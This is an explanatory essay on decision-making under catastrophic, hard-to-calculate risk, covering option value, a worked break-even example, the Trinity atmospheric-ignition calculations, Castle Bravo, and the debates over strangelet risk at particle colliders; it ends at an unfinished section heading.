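# Should a powerful technology wait until its risks can be calculated with confidence?

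## Three positions on waiting, and what waiting costs

Some technologies could bring large benefits but also carry a chance, usually small and hard to estimate, of a very large disaster. Examples include nuclear reactors, genetically altered organisms and advanced artificial intelligence. Since the 1940s, scientists, governments and companies have repeatedly had to choose between deploying such a technology and holding it back while people study the danger. They have often disagreed about the facts, and also about the more basic question of how good a calculation of the risk has to be before anyone may act on it.

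Three positions recur. The calculation-first position is that deployment should wait until someone has calculated the risk with confidence and found it acceptable. The incalculability position is that nobody can compute the risk accurately enough to decide the matter. The calculate-then-act position is that people should calculate as well as the available time allows and then act decisively on the result. Whichever position is right, people lose something while a technology stays out of use. This loss, the cost of delay, may be lives, knowledge, money or a lead over a rival.

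### Calculating first, and calculating against the clock

One of the best arguments for calculating first is a story the English mathematician Clifford told in *The Ethics of Belief* in 1877. A shipowner is about to send an old, poorly built ship to sea with emigrants aboard. He doubts that it is safe, but an overhaul would be expensive, so he convinces himself that the ship is safe by remembering how many voyages it has survived. It sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him guilty of the deaths, and would hold him just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because he "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him".

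The story is persuasive because the passengers bear the danger while the owner saves the money, and because past voyages are poor evidence about a worn hull. Both points apply to new technology. Developers gain from an early release while strangers bear much of the risk, and a run of successes at a small scale may be poor evidence about a larger one.

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, made the same demand in an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. It asked that developers build powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive". The economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) quote the letter in *Technology Speed Limits* and judge it premature in hindsight, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. Clifford would not have accepted that reply, because a ship's safe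 arrival does not show that its owner was right to skip the inspection. I think most readers of his story would side with him.

The story leaves out any serious harm from delay, since an overhaul takes only money and a few weeks. If the emigrants had been dying of fever on the quay, waiting for a full inspection would have killed some of them, and the owner's guilt would be much harder to establish. People who insist on calculating the risks first accept deaths like these. They also accept that the wait may never end, because they may never be able to calculate the risks with confidence.

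Clifford himself allows for the calculate-then-act position. He grants that people often have a duty to act on probabilities too weak to justify belief, because acting and watching the results is how they get better evidence. Supporters of acting on a deadline add that postponing a decision is also a decision, with victims of its own. On this view, study is worth continuing only while it is likely to prevent more harm than the delay causes. This rule will sometimes lead to disaster. A society that takes a hundred separate gambles, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, has nearly a one-in-ten chance of suffering at least one.

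Both positions need a way to turn probabilities into a decision. The usual one is expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people is an expected loss of 1,000 lives. If a technology carries that risk but would certainly save 5,000 lives, its expected value is 4,000 lives saved, though that figure is wrong if the one-in-a-thousand estimate is wrong.

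### When nobody can compute the odds

The economist Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, sorted probabilities by where they come from. The chance of throwing a six follows from the symmetry of the die. The chance that a building will burn comes from records of many buildings. But a manufacturer considering a large factory extension has neither symmetry nor records to go on, because there are too few similar cases. The manufacturer can only make an estimate and then estimate how far to trust it.

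Knight reserved "risk" for chances that people can measure and "uncertainty" for those they cannot. Champagne makers know roughly what share of their bottles will burst, so they treat the breakage as a fixed cost. Nobody can do the same with a unique event. Later writers use "deep uncertainty" for a situation where no one can confidently assign a probability, and the first deployment of a new kind of technology often looks like one.

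People who hold the incalculability position share this starting point but reach opposite conclusions. Some conclude that one should abstain. The essay *Technology and Responsibility* describes an older world, that of the chorus in *Antigone*, in which people saw their inroads into nature as superficial and unable to upset its balance. In such a world, a wrong guess does limited damage. Abstainers argue that some modern technologies have removed that limit, so ignorance of the odds is itself a reason to hold back. The same argument can support the precautionary principle, a family of rules that permit or require protective action before anyone has proved harm. Abstaining means giving up the technology's whole benefit, possibly forever, even if the technology was harmless all along.

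Others use the same premise to argue against waiting. Keynes (1937) wrote in *The General Theory of Employment* that on matters such as the prospect of a European war or the obsolescence of a new invention, "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". People must act anyway, so they behave as if they had properly added up the advantages and disadvantages. Keynes was describing economic life, and mocking economists a little, rather than setting a rule for dangerous technology, but the argument also applies there. If a trustworthy number will never arrive, people who wait for it suffer the delay and gain nothing from it. Those who go ahead for this reason have to accept a danger whose size they admit they cannot state.

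So the premise that the risk is incalculable is not enough to decide what to do. Knight made a similar point. He wrote that in a single, isolated case, it makes no difference to a person's conduct whether the uncertainty is measurable, because the person forms an estimate and treats it like any other probability. He thought few cases were truly isolated, since gains and losses tend to offset one another over a lifetime, but he made an exception for decisions that put a whole fortune or a life at stake. A possible catastrophe falls under that exception, so some estimate will guide the choice even if the risk is incalculable. This is a problem for anyone who thinks incalculability ends the discussion, but it does not refute the abstainer. Knight also held that the size of the stakes should affect a person's attitude, and that action depends as much on confidence in an opinion as on the opinion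 itself.

### Why waiting can be worth something

Another argument for delay requires neither distrust of numbers nor special fear of disaster. Arrow and Fisher made it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Henry made it independently the same year in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Suppose planners do not know how much people will value the forest in future, so they compare the average of its possible values with the value of the road. Henry proved that planners who work this way will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are not particularly averse to risk.

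The reason is that the average ignores what the planners could do later. The OECD's guide *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* illustrates this with a forest that farmers could clear. If the owner waits and the forest turns out to be very valuable, preserving it yields 320 and clearing it yields 140. If it turns out to have little value, preserving it yields 60 and clearing it still yields 140. Suppose the two cases are equally likely. An owner who commits today to preserving the forest forever can expect 190, the average of 320 and 60. An owner who waits to find out can preserve it in the first case and clear it in the second, and so can expect 230, the average of 320 and 140. The difference of 40 is the option value, which is the value of keeping an irreversible choice open while learning more.

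In the notation of Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, slightly simplified, with P for the later value of preserving and D for that of developing:

option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

Here E means the expected value and max means the larger of the two values. The first term is the value someone can expect if they learn the facts before choosing, and the second is what they can expect if they must choose using only averages. The first can never be smaller than the second, so option value is never negative.

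It can, however, be zero. If the owner will know no more next year than today, next year's choice will also rest on averages, and the two terms are equal. Fisher says that postponement then gains nothing. Irreversibility therefore favours waiting only when waiting brings information that could change the decision. Even then, full development now can still be the best choice, as Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value*, correcting a common misreading of the 1974 result. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, argues that an investor should commit to an irreversible project only when deferring it would cost more than the expected value of the information.

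The source of the information also matters. Laboratory research on rainforest plants can reveal their medical uses while the forest stands, but somebody has to drill to learn whether an offshore field holds oil. Fisher and Hanemann accept that the case for some development now is stronger when development is the only way to get the information. The timing of the research can matter too. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a 2026 paper on the pace of AI, considers when to insert an extra period of learning, and finds that postponing it is worthwhile only if stronger models make the research more productive and knowledge gained early would have faded.

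Delay can also do permanent harm. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs one way. One example is a patient who dies while regulators study a drug. The OECD makes a similar point about climate policy, where acting early spends money that nobody can recover and acting late permits warming that nobody can reverse. The option-value argument differs in its concern with lost choices. Deaths during a delay are permanent, but society can still choose to deploy the technology later, whereas it may no longer have that choice after a catastrophic deployment.

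### A worked example

Suppose a technology would save 100,000 lives a year for 30 years, or 3 million in all, but may kill 100 million people once, at deployment. A one-year study would detect the danger perfectly. The study costs 100,000 lives, those the technology would have saved that year. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, and count the benefits in full even if the catastrophe occurs. The expected number of lives saved, after subtracting those lost, is then:

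deploy now: 3,000,000 − 100,000,000p

study first: 2,900,000 × (1 − p)

The second line is short because the study always detects a real danger, in which case nobody deploys the technology and it neither saves nor kills anyone. The two lines are equal when 97,100,000p = 100,000, so p is about 0.10%. This is the break-even probability, the chance of catastrophe at which deploying now and waiting are equally good.

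Bernanke's comparison gives the same answer. If the danger is real, the study prevents 100 million deaths and gives up 2.9 million lives' worth of benefits, a net gain of 97.1 million lives. The information is therefore worth 97.1 million lives times p, and getting it gives up 100,000 lives' worth of benefits.

If the study detects a real danger only half the time, then in the other half of those cases the technology is released a year late and still kills 100 million people. The expected value of studying first falls to 2,900,000 − 51,450,000p, and the break-even probability rises to about 0.21%. A study that could never detect the danger would lose 100,000 lives at every value of p.

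| Probability of catastrophe | Deploy now | Study first, perfect detection | Study first, half detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2,990,000 | 2,899,710 | 2,894,855 |
| 0.05% | 2,950,000 | 2,898,550 | 2,874,275 |
| 0.5% | 2,500,000 | 2,885,500 | 2,642,750 |
| 1% | 2,000,000 | 2,871,000 | 2,385,500 |

If the risk is 0.5%, waiting is better with either study, and if it is 0.05%, deploying now is better. An estimate of "between 0.01% and 1%" is therefore too wide to settle the choice. Picking the middle of the range doesn't help much, because the result depends on how the middle is calculated. The ordinary midpoint is about 0.5%, where waiting is clearly better, but the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 0.1%, which is almost exactly the break-even point.

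There is still a reasonable case for waiting. With the perfect study, waiting when the true figure is 0.01% loses about 90,000 more lives in expectation than deploying, while deploying when it is 1% loses about 871,000 more than waiting. A person who wants to avoid the larger mistake will wait. But this depends heavily on the study taking one year. If it took ten, a million lives would be lost during the wait, the break-even probability would rise to about 1.02%, and deploying now would be better across the entire range. A vague estimate is good enough when its whole range falls on one side of the break-even point.

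The break-even probability depends heavily on the size of the disaster. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, a perfect one-year study is worth the delay at any probability above roughly one in 80,000. Few calculations are reliable at that level, because a flaw in the theory, model or arithmetic behind an estimate (argument error) may be more likely than the catastrophe itself. The break-even calculation also treats 100 million deaths in a single disaster as exactly 100 million times as bad as one death. If such a disaster would also wreck the institutions that survivors depend on, the loss is larger and the break-even probability is lower.

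The example allows only two choices because all the harm comes at once. Where harm grows with use, people can also deploy a technology in stages, widening its use as evidence of safety accumulates. Koh and Sanguanmoo analyse a version of this in which a regulator caps how fast a firm may scale up a technology and adjusts the cap as information comes in. In their model, such a cap gives society the best worst-case guarantee when the regulator does not know what the firm knows or wants. They leave open where to set the cap.

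Real decisions rarely come with figures this clean, but the same considerations apply. One is the quality of the calculation, including what it left out and whether its whole range fell on one side of the break-even point. Another is what people could have learned by waiting, where a named experiment counts for much more than a general hope of knowing better later. The losses from delay also need to be estimated, and those who bore them identified. Finally, it matters whether anyone could have undone the step, as a company can by withdrawing a drug from pharmacies but nobody can once a virus has begun to spread.

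## The fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb are the usual example of people who calculated a catastrophic risk as well as they could and then acted. Some of them feared that the explosion would start a nuclear reaction in the air that would burn up the whole atmosphere and leave nobody alive to learn from the mistake.

### From Berkeley to the Trinity test

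In July 1942 a small group of theorists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss how a nuclear bomb might work. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski among them. The bomb they planned would get its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Teller was already thinking about a bigger weapon, in which the heat of a fission explosion would fuse the nuclei of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and release much more energy. According to *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe told the journalist Horgan in 1991 that Teller came into the office one day and asked about the air, which is mostly nitrogen. Nitrogen nuclei also release energy when they fuse.

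Teller's earliest calculations exaggerated the danger because of an argument error. *Manhattan District History*, the official account of Los Alamos (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), records that he had ignored radiation, which removes energy from hot matter at a rate that rises steeply with temperature. Because he left out that loss, his figures implied that a fission bomb would ignite the light elements in the Earth's crust.

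J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct Los Alamos, took the question seriously enough to cross half the country by train that summer to see Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory and was the leading expert on how light scatters off electrons. Drawing on Compton's memoir, Wiescher and Langanke (2024) relate in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that the two men talked at Compton's lake house in Michigan and concluded that they needed further experiments to be sure the air would not ignite. They let work on the bomb continue in the meantime. This was easier to justify because building a bomb could not ignite the air, and they had until the first test, three years away, to find an answer.

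Bethe had worked on the problem himself and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". Konopinski later made more careful calculations at Los Alamos, and Bethe thought they settled the matter. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so, according to Wiescher and Langanke, the scientists could not completely rule out ignition.

The test, code-named Trinity, took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Enrico Fermi offered to take bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire, which Bethe understood as a joke to relieve the tension. The serious bets were about the size of the explosion. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* lists some of them: Norman Ramsey chose zero, Oppenheimer the equivalent of 300 tons of TNT, Bethe 8,000 tons and Teller 45,000. The actual yield was about 18,000 tons. Even the physicists who built the bomb could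 not agree on how powerful it would be, but their disagreement did not weaken the case against ignition, which held for every yield on the list.

The flash lasted longer than James Conant, a senior administrator of the project, had expected, and for a moment he thought the atmosphere had caught fire. Bethe said he had worried instead that the initiator, a part he had helped to design, would fail and the bomb would fizzle.

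### What the physicists calculated

The fullest written version of the argument is *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602), a secret Los Alamos report by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller dated August 1946. Because it came thirteen months after the Trinity test, it is uncertain evidence of what anyone had worked out beforehand. Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that the risks had been greater at the first test, because the scientists' conclusions then rested on longer extrapolations from known facts.

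An ordinary fire spreads if burning material heats its surroundings faster than they can cool, and a nuclear reaction in air would have to do the same. The report therefore compares the rate at which fusing nitrogen adds energy to the air with the rate at which the hot air loses energy as radiation.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated the gain from a reaction in which two nitrogen nuclei collide and rearrange themselves into a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus. The reaction releases at most 17.7 MeV (million electronvolts, a unit for the energy of nuclear reactions), and they assumed that it always released the full amount. They also needed the cross section, the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another, which determines how often collisions lead to fusion. They had no measurements of it, so they used the physical size of the nuclei, which assumes that nuclei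 fuse whenever they touch. In one version of the calculation they applied this figure to slow nuclei too, although these hardly ever touch because they repel each other electrically. A more realistic version accounted for the repulsion, using a theory by the physicist George Gamow.

The loss comes from electrons. Hot nuclei pass energy to the electrons around them, and the electrons emit X-rays as they change direction. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes. The three physicists then defined a safety factor:

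safety factor = rate of energy loss to radiation ÷ rate of energy gain from fusion

While this number stays above 1, the air cools and the reaction dies out. Where data were missing, the physicists deliberately overestimated the danger. For example, they left out several effects that would have reduced the energy a bomb could put into the air, because they could not be certain of them.

Even so, they found that the losses always exceeded the gains. But the safety factor shrank quickly as the temperature rose, which troubled them. It falls to about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV, or roughly 116 billion degrees, according to the report's abstract, which Today I Found Out reprints. That is a thin margin for a calculation that relied on an unmeasured cross section. If nitrogen had fused only 60% more readily at that temperature than they assumed, the gains would have equaled the losses.

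No bomb could get the air anywhere near that hot. Bethe (1946) estimated in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the air or water around an atomic bomb reaches about a million degrees, roughly 100,000 times cooler than the dangerous temperature. Much of the heat goes into the bomb's inert parts, which weigh many times more than its nuclear fuel. The centre of an ordinary star is some twenty times hotter than the air around the bomb, and even there, Bethe noted, the reaction between hydrogen and carbon would take several million years to use up the carbon. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated that to heat enough air to the dangerous temperature, a bomb would need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, the size of a ball over twelve metres across. They added that in so large a fireball, escaping X-rays would collide with hot electrons and carry off still more energy.

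Bethe also addressed the objection that this reasoning stretched existing knowledge too far. He agreed that physicists should be wary of extrapolating to energies higher than they had studied, where new phenomena were sure to appear. But the particles around a bomb have lower energies than those in ordinary laboratory experiments, and Gamow's theory had worked in every test on light nuclei at low energy. The most likely source of error was a resonance, a particular energy at which nuclei react unusually readily. Bethe wrote that even the strongest possible resonance would leave the reaction many powers of ten short of sustaining itself. As a separate check, he noted that the elements in air and water are common in stars, where they would have burned up long ago if they reacted easily. He gave this less weight because physicists knew the temperatures inside stars only from theory.

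LA-602 ends less confidently than its abstract, which describes a chain reaction in air as impossible. The three physicists conclude that it is "unreasonable to expect" the nitrogen reaction to spread, and that unlimited spread is less likely still. They leave open a remote possibility that the atmosphere could burn in some less simple way they had not analysed. They also warn that a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might still cause worldwide disaster through shock and radioactive contamination. They call further work "highly desirable" because their argument is complicated and lacks a satisfactory experimental basis.

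Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in high-pressure physics, had raised a more basic objection that March, before the US Navy's planned underwater test. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he told Bethe that, to an outsider, the argument for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak". This is a calculation-first objection. Exaggerating the danger at every step answers only part of it, because that policy protects against wrong numbers but not against a reaction that nobody has thought of.

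### The later measurements

The experiments that Compton and Oppenheimer had wanted came about a decade after their talk. By then the United States was developing hydrogen bombs of up to 20 megatons (a megaton equals a million tons of TNT), and scientists had begun to worry that oxygen in seawater might fuse too. According to Wiescher and Langanke, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator in the early 1950s specifically to measure how readily nitrogen, oxygen and similar nuclei fuse. Because of secrecy, nobody told the experimenters directly why the data mattered. They found fusion less likely than LA-602 had assumed, so the report had erred on the safe side, as it was meant to.

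Interest revived in 1975, when the radiation physicist Horace Dudley warned in the *Bulletin* that a nuclear explosion might ignite the air or sea. The government asked the Lawrence Livermore laboratory for its view. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) reported new computer calculations, some of which exaggerated the danger far more than LA-602 had. The Livermore team made the nitrogen cross section five times the size of the nuclei themselves, for nuclei energetic enough to overcome their electrical repulsion. They then simulated a 375-megaton explosion, and the reactions in the air stopped after adding less than 2.5% to its energy. The team also modelled an ocean with more than 100 times its real concentration of deuterium, which did not burn either.

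By the option-value argument, delaying Trinity for the Oak Ridge measurements would have been worthwhile only if they could have changed the decision. Ignition at a million degrees would have required nitrogen to react far more readily than any theory of the time allowed, so a better measurement of the cross section was very unlikely to matter. It mattered more for later weapons, and Bethe wrote in 1946 that scientists must examine the question again in detail before testing any improved bomb.

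### Three in a million

The best-known number in this story, three in a million, probably didn't come from a calculation. It appeared in 1959 in the novelist Pearl Buck's account of a conversation with Compton, published in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the Earth was more than about three in a million, and that calculation had put it slightly lower.

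Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have given such a figure. LA-602 contains no probability of catastrophe and no basis for deriving one. Turning its safety factor into a probability would require knowing how likely the assumptions were to be wrong, and by how much. In 2000 Kent asked Bethe about the figure through the physicist Kurt Gottfried. Bethe answered that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Bethe had earlier written that ignition was impossible, and so not a matter of probabilities.

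Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* questions how much of Buck's interview with Compton really took place, since many of her quotations match his 1956 memoir almost word for word. Bethe thought she had misunderstood Compton completely. Kent concludes that she reported him correctly, because Compton would surely have corrected the record if the press had wrongly described him as gambling with the future of humanity, and as far as Kent knew, he never tried. That inference seems fair for the limit Compton was said to have set. The claim that a calculation had met the limit is much weaker, because Bethe said that Compton had seen neither Bethe's work nor Konopinski's.

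Compton's limit of three in a million is odd even as a statement of values. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so that chance of killing them all gives an expected loss of roughly 7,000 lives. If the risk and the benefit balanced at that probability, then going ahead was also worth only about 7,000 lives, in a war that killed tens of millions. Someone who counted only people alive at the time, and who thought the bomb might decide the war, should have accepted a much larger risk. The limit makes more sense if Compton thought human extinction was far worse than the deaths of everyone alive, and Buck quotes him as dreading "the final curtain on mankind". Kent argues for limits many orders of magnitude stricter.

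### The fear of a German bomb

Compton and Oppenheimer pressed on in 1942 because they believed German scientists were working on the same weapon. If they were right, each month of delay increased the chance that Hitler would get the bomb first. Unlike the deaths that a withheld medicine would have prevented, the harm from this delay depended on what a rival was doing in secret. Even so, according to Buck, Compton said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity.

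The Americans were in much less of a race than they feared. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Germany had mostly given up on a bomb by 1942, the year Oppenheimer took the train to see Compton. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, later recalled asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue without limit, and getting no definite answer. Hitler was not pleased that Earth might become a glowing star. But Nautilus attributes the German decision to the scientists' doubts that they could deliver a bomb in time to affect the war, and the money went to rockets instead.

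The Americans could not have known all this in 1942, and it was reasonable to assume the worst about an enemy with excellent physicists. But Germany surrendered in May 1945, ten weeks before Trinity, and after that there was no German bomb to beat. People were still dying every day in the war with Japan, which was a reason for haste to anyone who expected the bomb to end it. That was a weaker justification for risking the atmosphere than the one Compton had given, since Japan was not about to impose a nuclear-armed tyranny on the world.

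The case for delaying the test depended on how much risk of ignition remained. Bethe regarded ignition as impossible, so for him even a trivial disadvantage of delay justified going ahead. Compton, by Bethe's account, never stopped worrying. For someone with that worry, the German surrender was a good reason to ask for Konopinski's calculations before the test, and waiting a few weeks to read them would have been a minor setback compared with what he thought was at stake.

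### Castle Bravo

Nine years later, Los Alamos got a different calculation badly wrong: the yield of a hydrogen bomb. It tested the bomb at Bikini in the Pacific on 1 March 1954, in a shot called Castle Bravo. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons, while Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives it as 5 to 6. The actual yield was 15 megatons, the largest of any nuclear explosion the United States has set off.

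The mistake concerned the fuel, a compound of lithium and deuterium. About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, which produces tritium when neutrons strike it. The designers were counting on this tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen that fuses very readily with deuterium. Most of the rest of the lithium was lithium-7, and they expected little from it. But the fast neutrons that fusion releases can also break up lithium-7, which produces more tritium. The extra tritium fused, and the explosion was more than twice as large as predicted.

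Scientists knew little about lithium-7 at the time. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, found that scientists took little interest in how either kind of lithium responds to such fast neutrons until 1953, probably because few laboratories could produce them. One of the first published estimates of tritium production from lithium-7 appeared on the day of the test. It was about one-seventh of the modern value, although it covered only one of the possible reactions.

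Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles. It irradiated residents of nearby islands, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The public outcry contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

The calculation about the atmosphere was safer partly because Konopinski, Marvin and Teller only had to show that fusion could not produce energy faster than radiation carried it away. They could therefore use very pessimistic values for every uncertain number. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb, by contrast, were trying to predict its actual yield. If they had also calculated a worst case in which lithium-7 was as good a fuel as lithium-6, they would have seen that the explosion might be much larger.

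The size of the safety margin also mattered, because a sevenfold error in the nitrogen cross section would have wiped out a safety factor of 1.6 but made no practical difference at the temperatures a real bomb could produce in air. Wiescher told Advanced Science News (*Could a nuclear explosion set Earth's atmosphere on fire?*, 2024) that the physicists did overlook one reaction, in which neutrons from the bombs would turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. The carbon-14 spread through the air and into living things, and archaeologists have since found it useful.

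A short delay might have prevented the error at Bikini. According to Bates and Chadwick, Los Alamos had an estimate for the lithium-7 reaction by July 1954, and most of the data behind it already existed. The work took about four months, but nobody had seen a reason to do it until the bomb went off.

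## Particle colliders and whether very small probabilities can be trusted

In 1999 physicists again had to consider whether an experiment might destroy the Earth, this time without wartime pressure. Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine built to collide gold nuclei at almost the speed of light. In 2008 CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, started the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC). No lives depended on either machine starting on time. Physicists also estimated the probability of disaster to be so low that the main worry became whether anyone could trust such small numbers.

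### Strangelets, vacuum decay and black holes

Public alarm began in July 1999, when *Scientific American* printed a reader's letter about black holes at Brookhaven with a reply by the theorist Frank Wilczek. As the legal scholar Eric Johnson recounts in *The Black Hole Case* (2009), Wilczek dismissed the danger from black holes but mentioned a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that the collider might make strangelets. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible". Newspapers took up the story anyway, and Brookhaven's director asked Wilczek and three colleagues to review the danger.

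Ordinary nuclei are made of two kinds of quark, up and down. A strangelet would be a lump of matter that also contains a third, heavier kind, the strange quark. In 1984 the physicist Edward Witten suggested that such matter might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. A positively charged strangelet would gather electrons and sit in a solid like an unusual atom. A negatively charged one would pull in and absorb a nucleus, capture electrons until it was negative again, and then pull in another nucleus. According to *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999), this could continue until the Earth was a ball about 100 metres in radius.

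*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Busza, Jaffe and colleagues, 1999) lists four conditions that would all have to hold for strange matter to cause a disaster. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it, called strangelets, would have to last long enough to do harm, a collision would have to produce one, and that strangelet would have to be negatively charged. The four reviewers thought each of these unlikely. For example, a strangelet is cold, but it would have to form in surroundings about ten times hotter than itself.

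Vacuum decay would be worse. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, and a violent enough collision might tip a tiny region into a lower one. That region would then expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The remaining fear was that a collision would concentrate enough energy to make a black hole, which would swallow the Earth. Busza and colleagues calculated that gravity at RHIC would be too weak for this by a factor of about 10^22.

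### The cosmic-ray argument

The best evidence against all three disasters is that similar collisions happen in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast nuclei from space, have been striking the Moon for about five billion years. Busza and colleagues estimated that this has produced about 10^28 energetic collisions between iron nuclei, compared with the 2 × 10^11 collisions between gold nuclei that RHIC would produce in ten years. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets at any appreciable rate, they would have destroyed the Moon.

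But cosmic-ray collisions on the Moon are not quite like those in a collider. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, the products fly off at nearly the speed of light, and a strangelet moving that fast would probably break up before it could stop. At RHIC two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet might emerge almost at rest.

Dar and colleagues therefore looked for head-on collisions in nature, which occasionally happen when two cosmic rays meet in space. A slow strangelet from such a collision would drift until it became part of a new star, then destroy it in something like a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years. From this, Dar and colleagues concluded that the chance of making a dangerous strangelet was below 10^-19 per collision, or less than 2 in 100 million over RHIC's ten years.

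They added that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Kent, the critic of Compton's risk figure, pointed out that this does not follow from their bound. RHIC would produce 10^19 collisions in that time, and a rate of 10^-19 per collision would mean one dangerous strangelet on average. The bound therefore allows the Earth's destruction to be more likely than not.

The first version of the Brookhaven review contained a similar mistake. Busza and colleagues wrote that some of their lunar limits left "a comfortable margin of error", but Kent calculated that one of those limits allowed a one-in-10,000 chance of destroying the Earth. He later suggested how the confusion might have arisen. If RHIC were nearly certain to make a dangerous strangelet, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 on the Moon, and it would have had practically no chance of surviving. But if RHIC had a one-in-10,000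 chance of making one, the expected number on the Moon would be one, and it would have had a 37% chance of surviving. So the Moon's survival almost rules out certain disaster but is weak evidence against a one-in-10,000 risk.

After Kent's criticism, Busza and colleagues withdrew the reassuring words. In their revised version they gave stronger bounds, but stated that they were not attempting to decide what risk is acceptable. They conceded that a strangelet might live long enough to start growing on Earth yet decay in space before reaching a star, in which case supernovae could not be used to estimate the risk. They relied instead on the theoretical arguments, which they found compelling. According to Kent, the US government had authorised RHIC partly on the strength of the first version, and Brookhaven's website still directed readers to it in April 2003.

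The table shows the revised lunar bounds and those of Dar and colleagues. The last column gives each bound multiplied by six billion, the number of people then alive.

| Evidence | Upper bound over ten years | Most expected deaths allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, iron hitting iron at lower energies | 2 × 10^-11 | 0.12 |
| Moon, heavy nuclei like gold hitting iron at lower energies | 2 × 10^-6 | 12,000 |
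| Moon, iron hitting iron at RHIC's energy | 10^-5 | 60,000 |
| Moon, heavy nuclei like gold hitting iron at RHIC's energy | no useful bound | no useful limit |
| Supernovae, rapid destruction | 2 × 10^-8 | 120 |
| Supernovae, slow destruction | 2 × 10^-6 | 12,000 |

The bounds differ so much because they depend on theory as well as observation. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) played devil's advocate and noted that the lunar bounds no longer hold if only collisions between two very heavy nuclei make strangelets. Anyone who relies on a bound of 2 in 100 billion has to be about that confident in every assumption behind it. Dar and colleagues admitted that their own method gave a safety margin about 53,000 times smaller for heavy-ion collisions at the LHC, which would make the bound for ten years there only about one in a thousand. They suggested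 recovering the margin with another theoretical assumption, that iron makes strangelets as readily as lead.

### How small a risk would be acceptable

Kent objected that a risk of even 2 in 100 million would mean 120 expected deaths. He argued that no government would have authorised the RHIC experiment if a radiation leak were certain to kill exactly 120 members of the public. Since people usually want to avoid large losses more than small ones, a chance of killing everyone should be at least as unacceptable as the certain loss of the same expected number of lives. De Rújula, who led CERN's safety panel, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. But that is an expected-value calculation, and anyone who rejects it needs another way to compare a tiny risk with an enormous loss.

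A better reply is that 120 is the most the evidence allows, and the true figure may be zero. Kent accepts this but argues that people who rely on a bound alone should be willing to go ahead even if the risk is as high as the bound.

He derived a stricter limit from British rules for storing nuclear waste. These require operators to keep reducing the risk of an accident that would typically kill about five people until it is below one in a million a year. That is an expected loss of 0.000005 lives a year. A risk of killing all six billion people alive would have the same expected loss if its probability were roughly 10^-15 a year. This limit is about three billion times stricter than the one attributed to Compton. If humanity could otherwise last another billion years, about 10^17 future lives are also at stake, and the limit falls to 10^-22 a year.

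Kent considers several objections. One is that the limit ignores the benefits of the research. He grants that these might justify a larger risk, but supporters would then have to argue that the risk was worth taking instead of calling it negligible. Another is the "asteroid test", which would accept any artificial risk smaller than the natural risk of extinction by an asteroid, about one in a billion a year. He replies that an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not excuse itself by saying that everyone dies eventually. That seems right, because the existence of an unavoidable danger doesn't justify adding an avoidable one.

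In practice, no safety report could show that an experiment meets the 10^-15 limit, because the chance of a mistake in the report would be far greater than one in a thousand trillion.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

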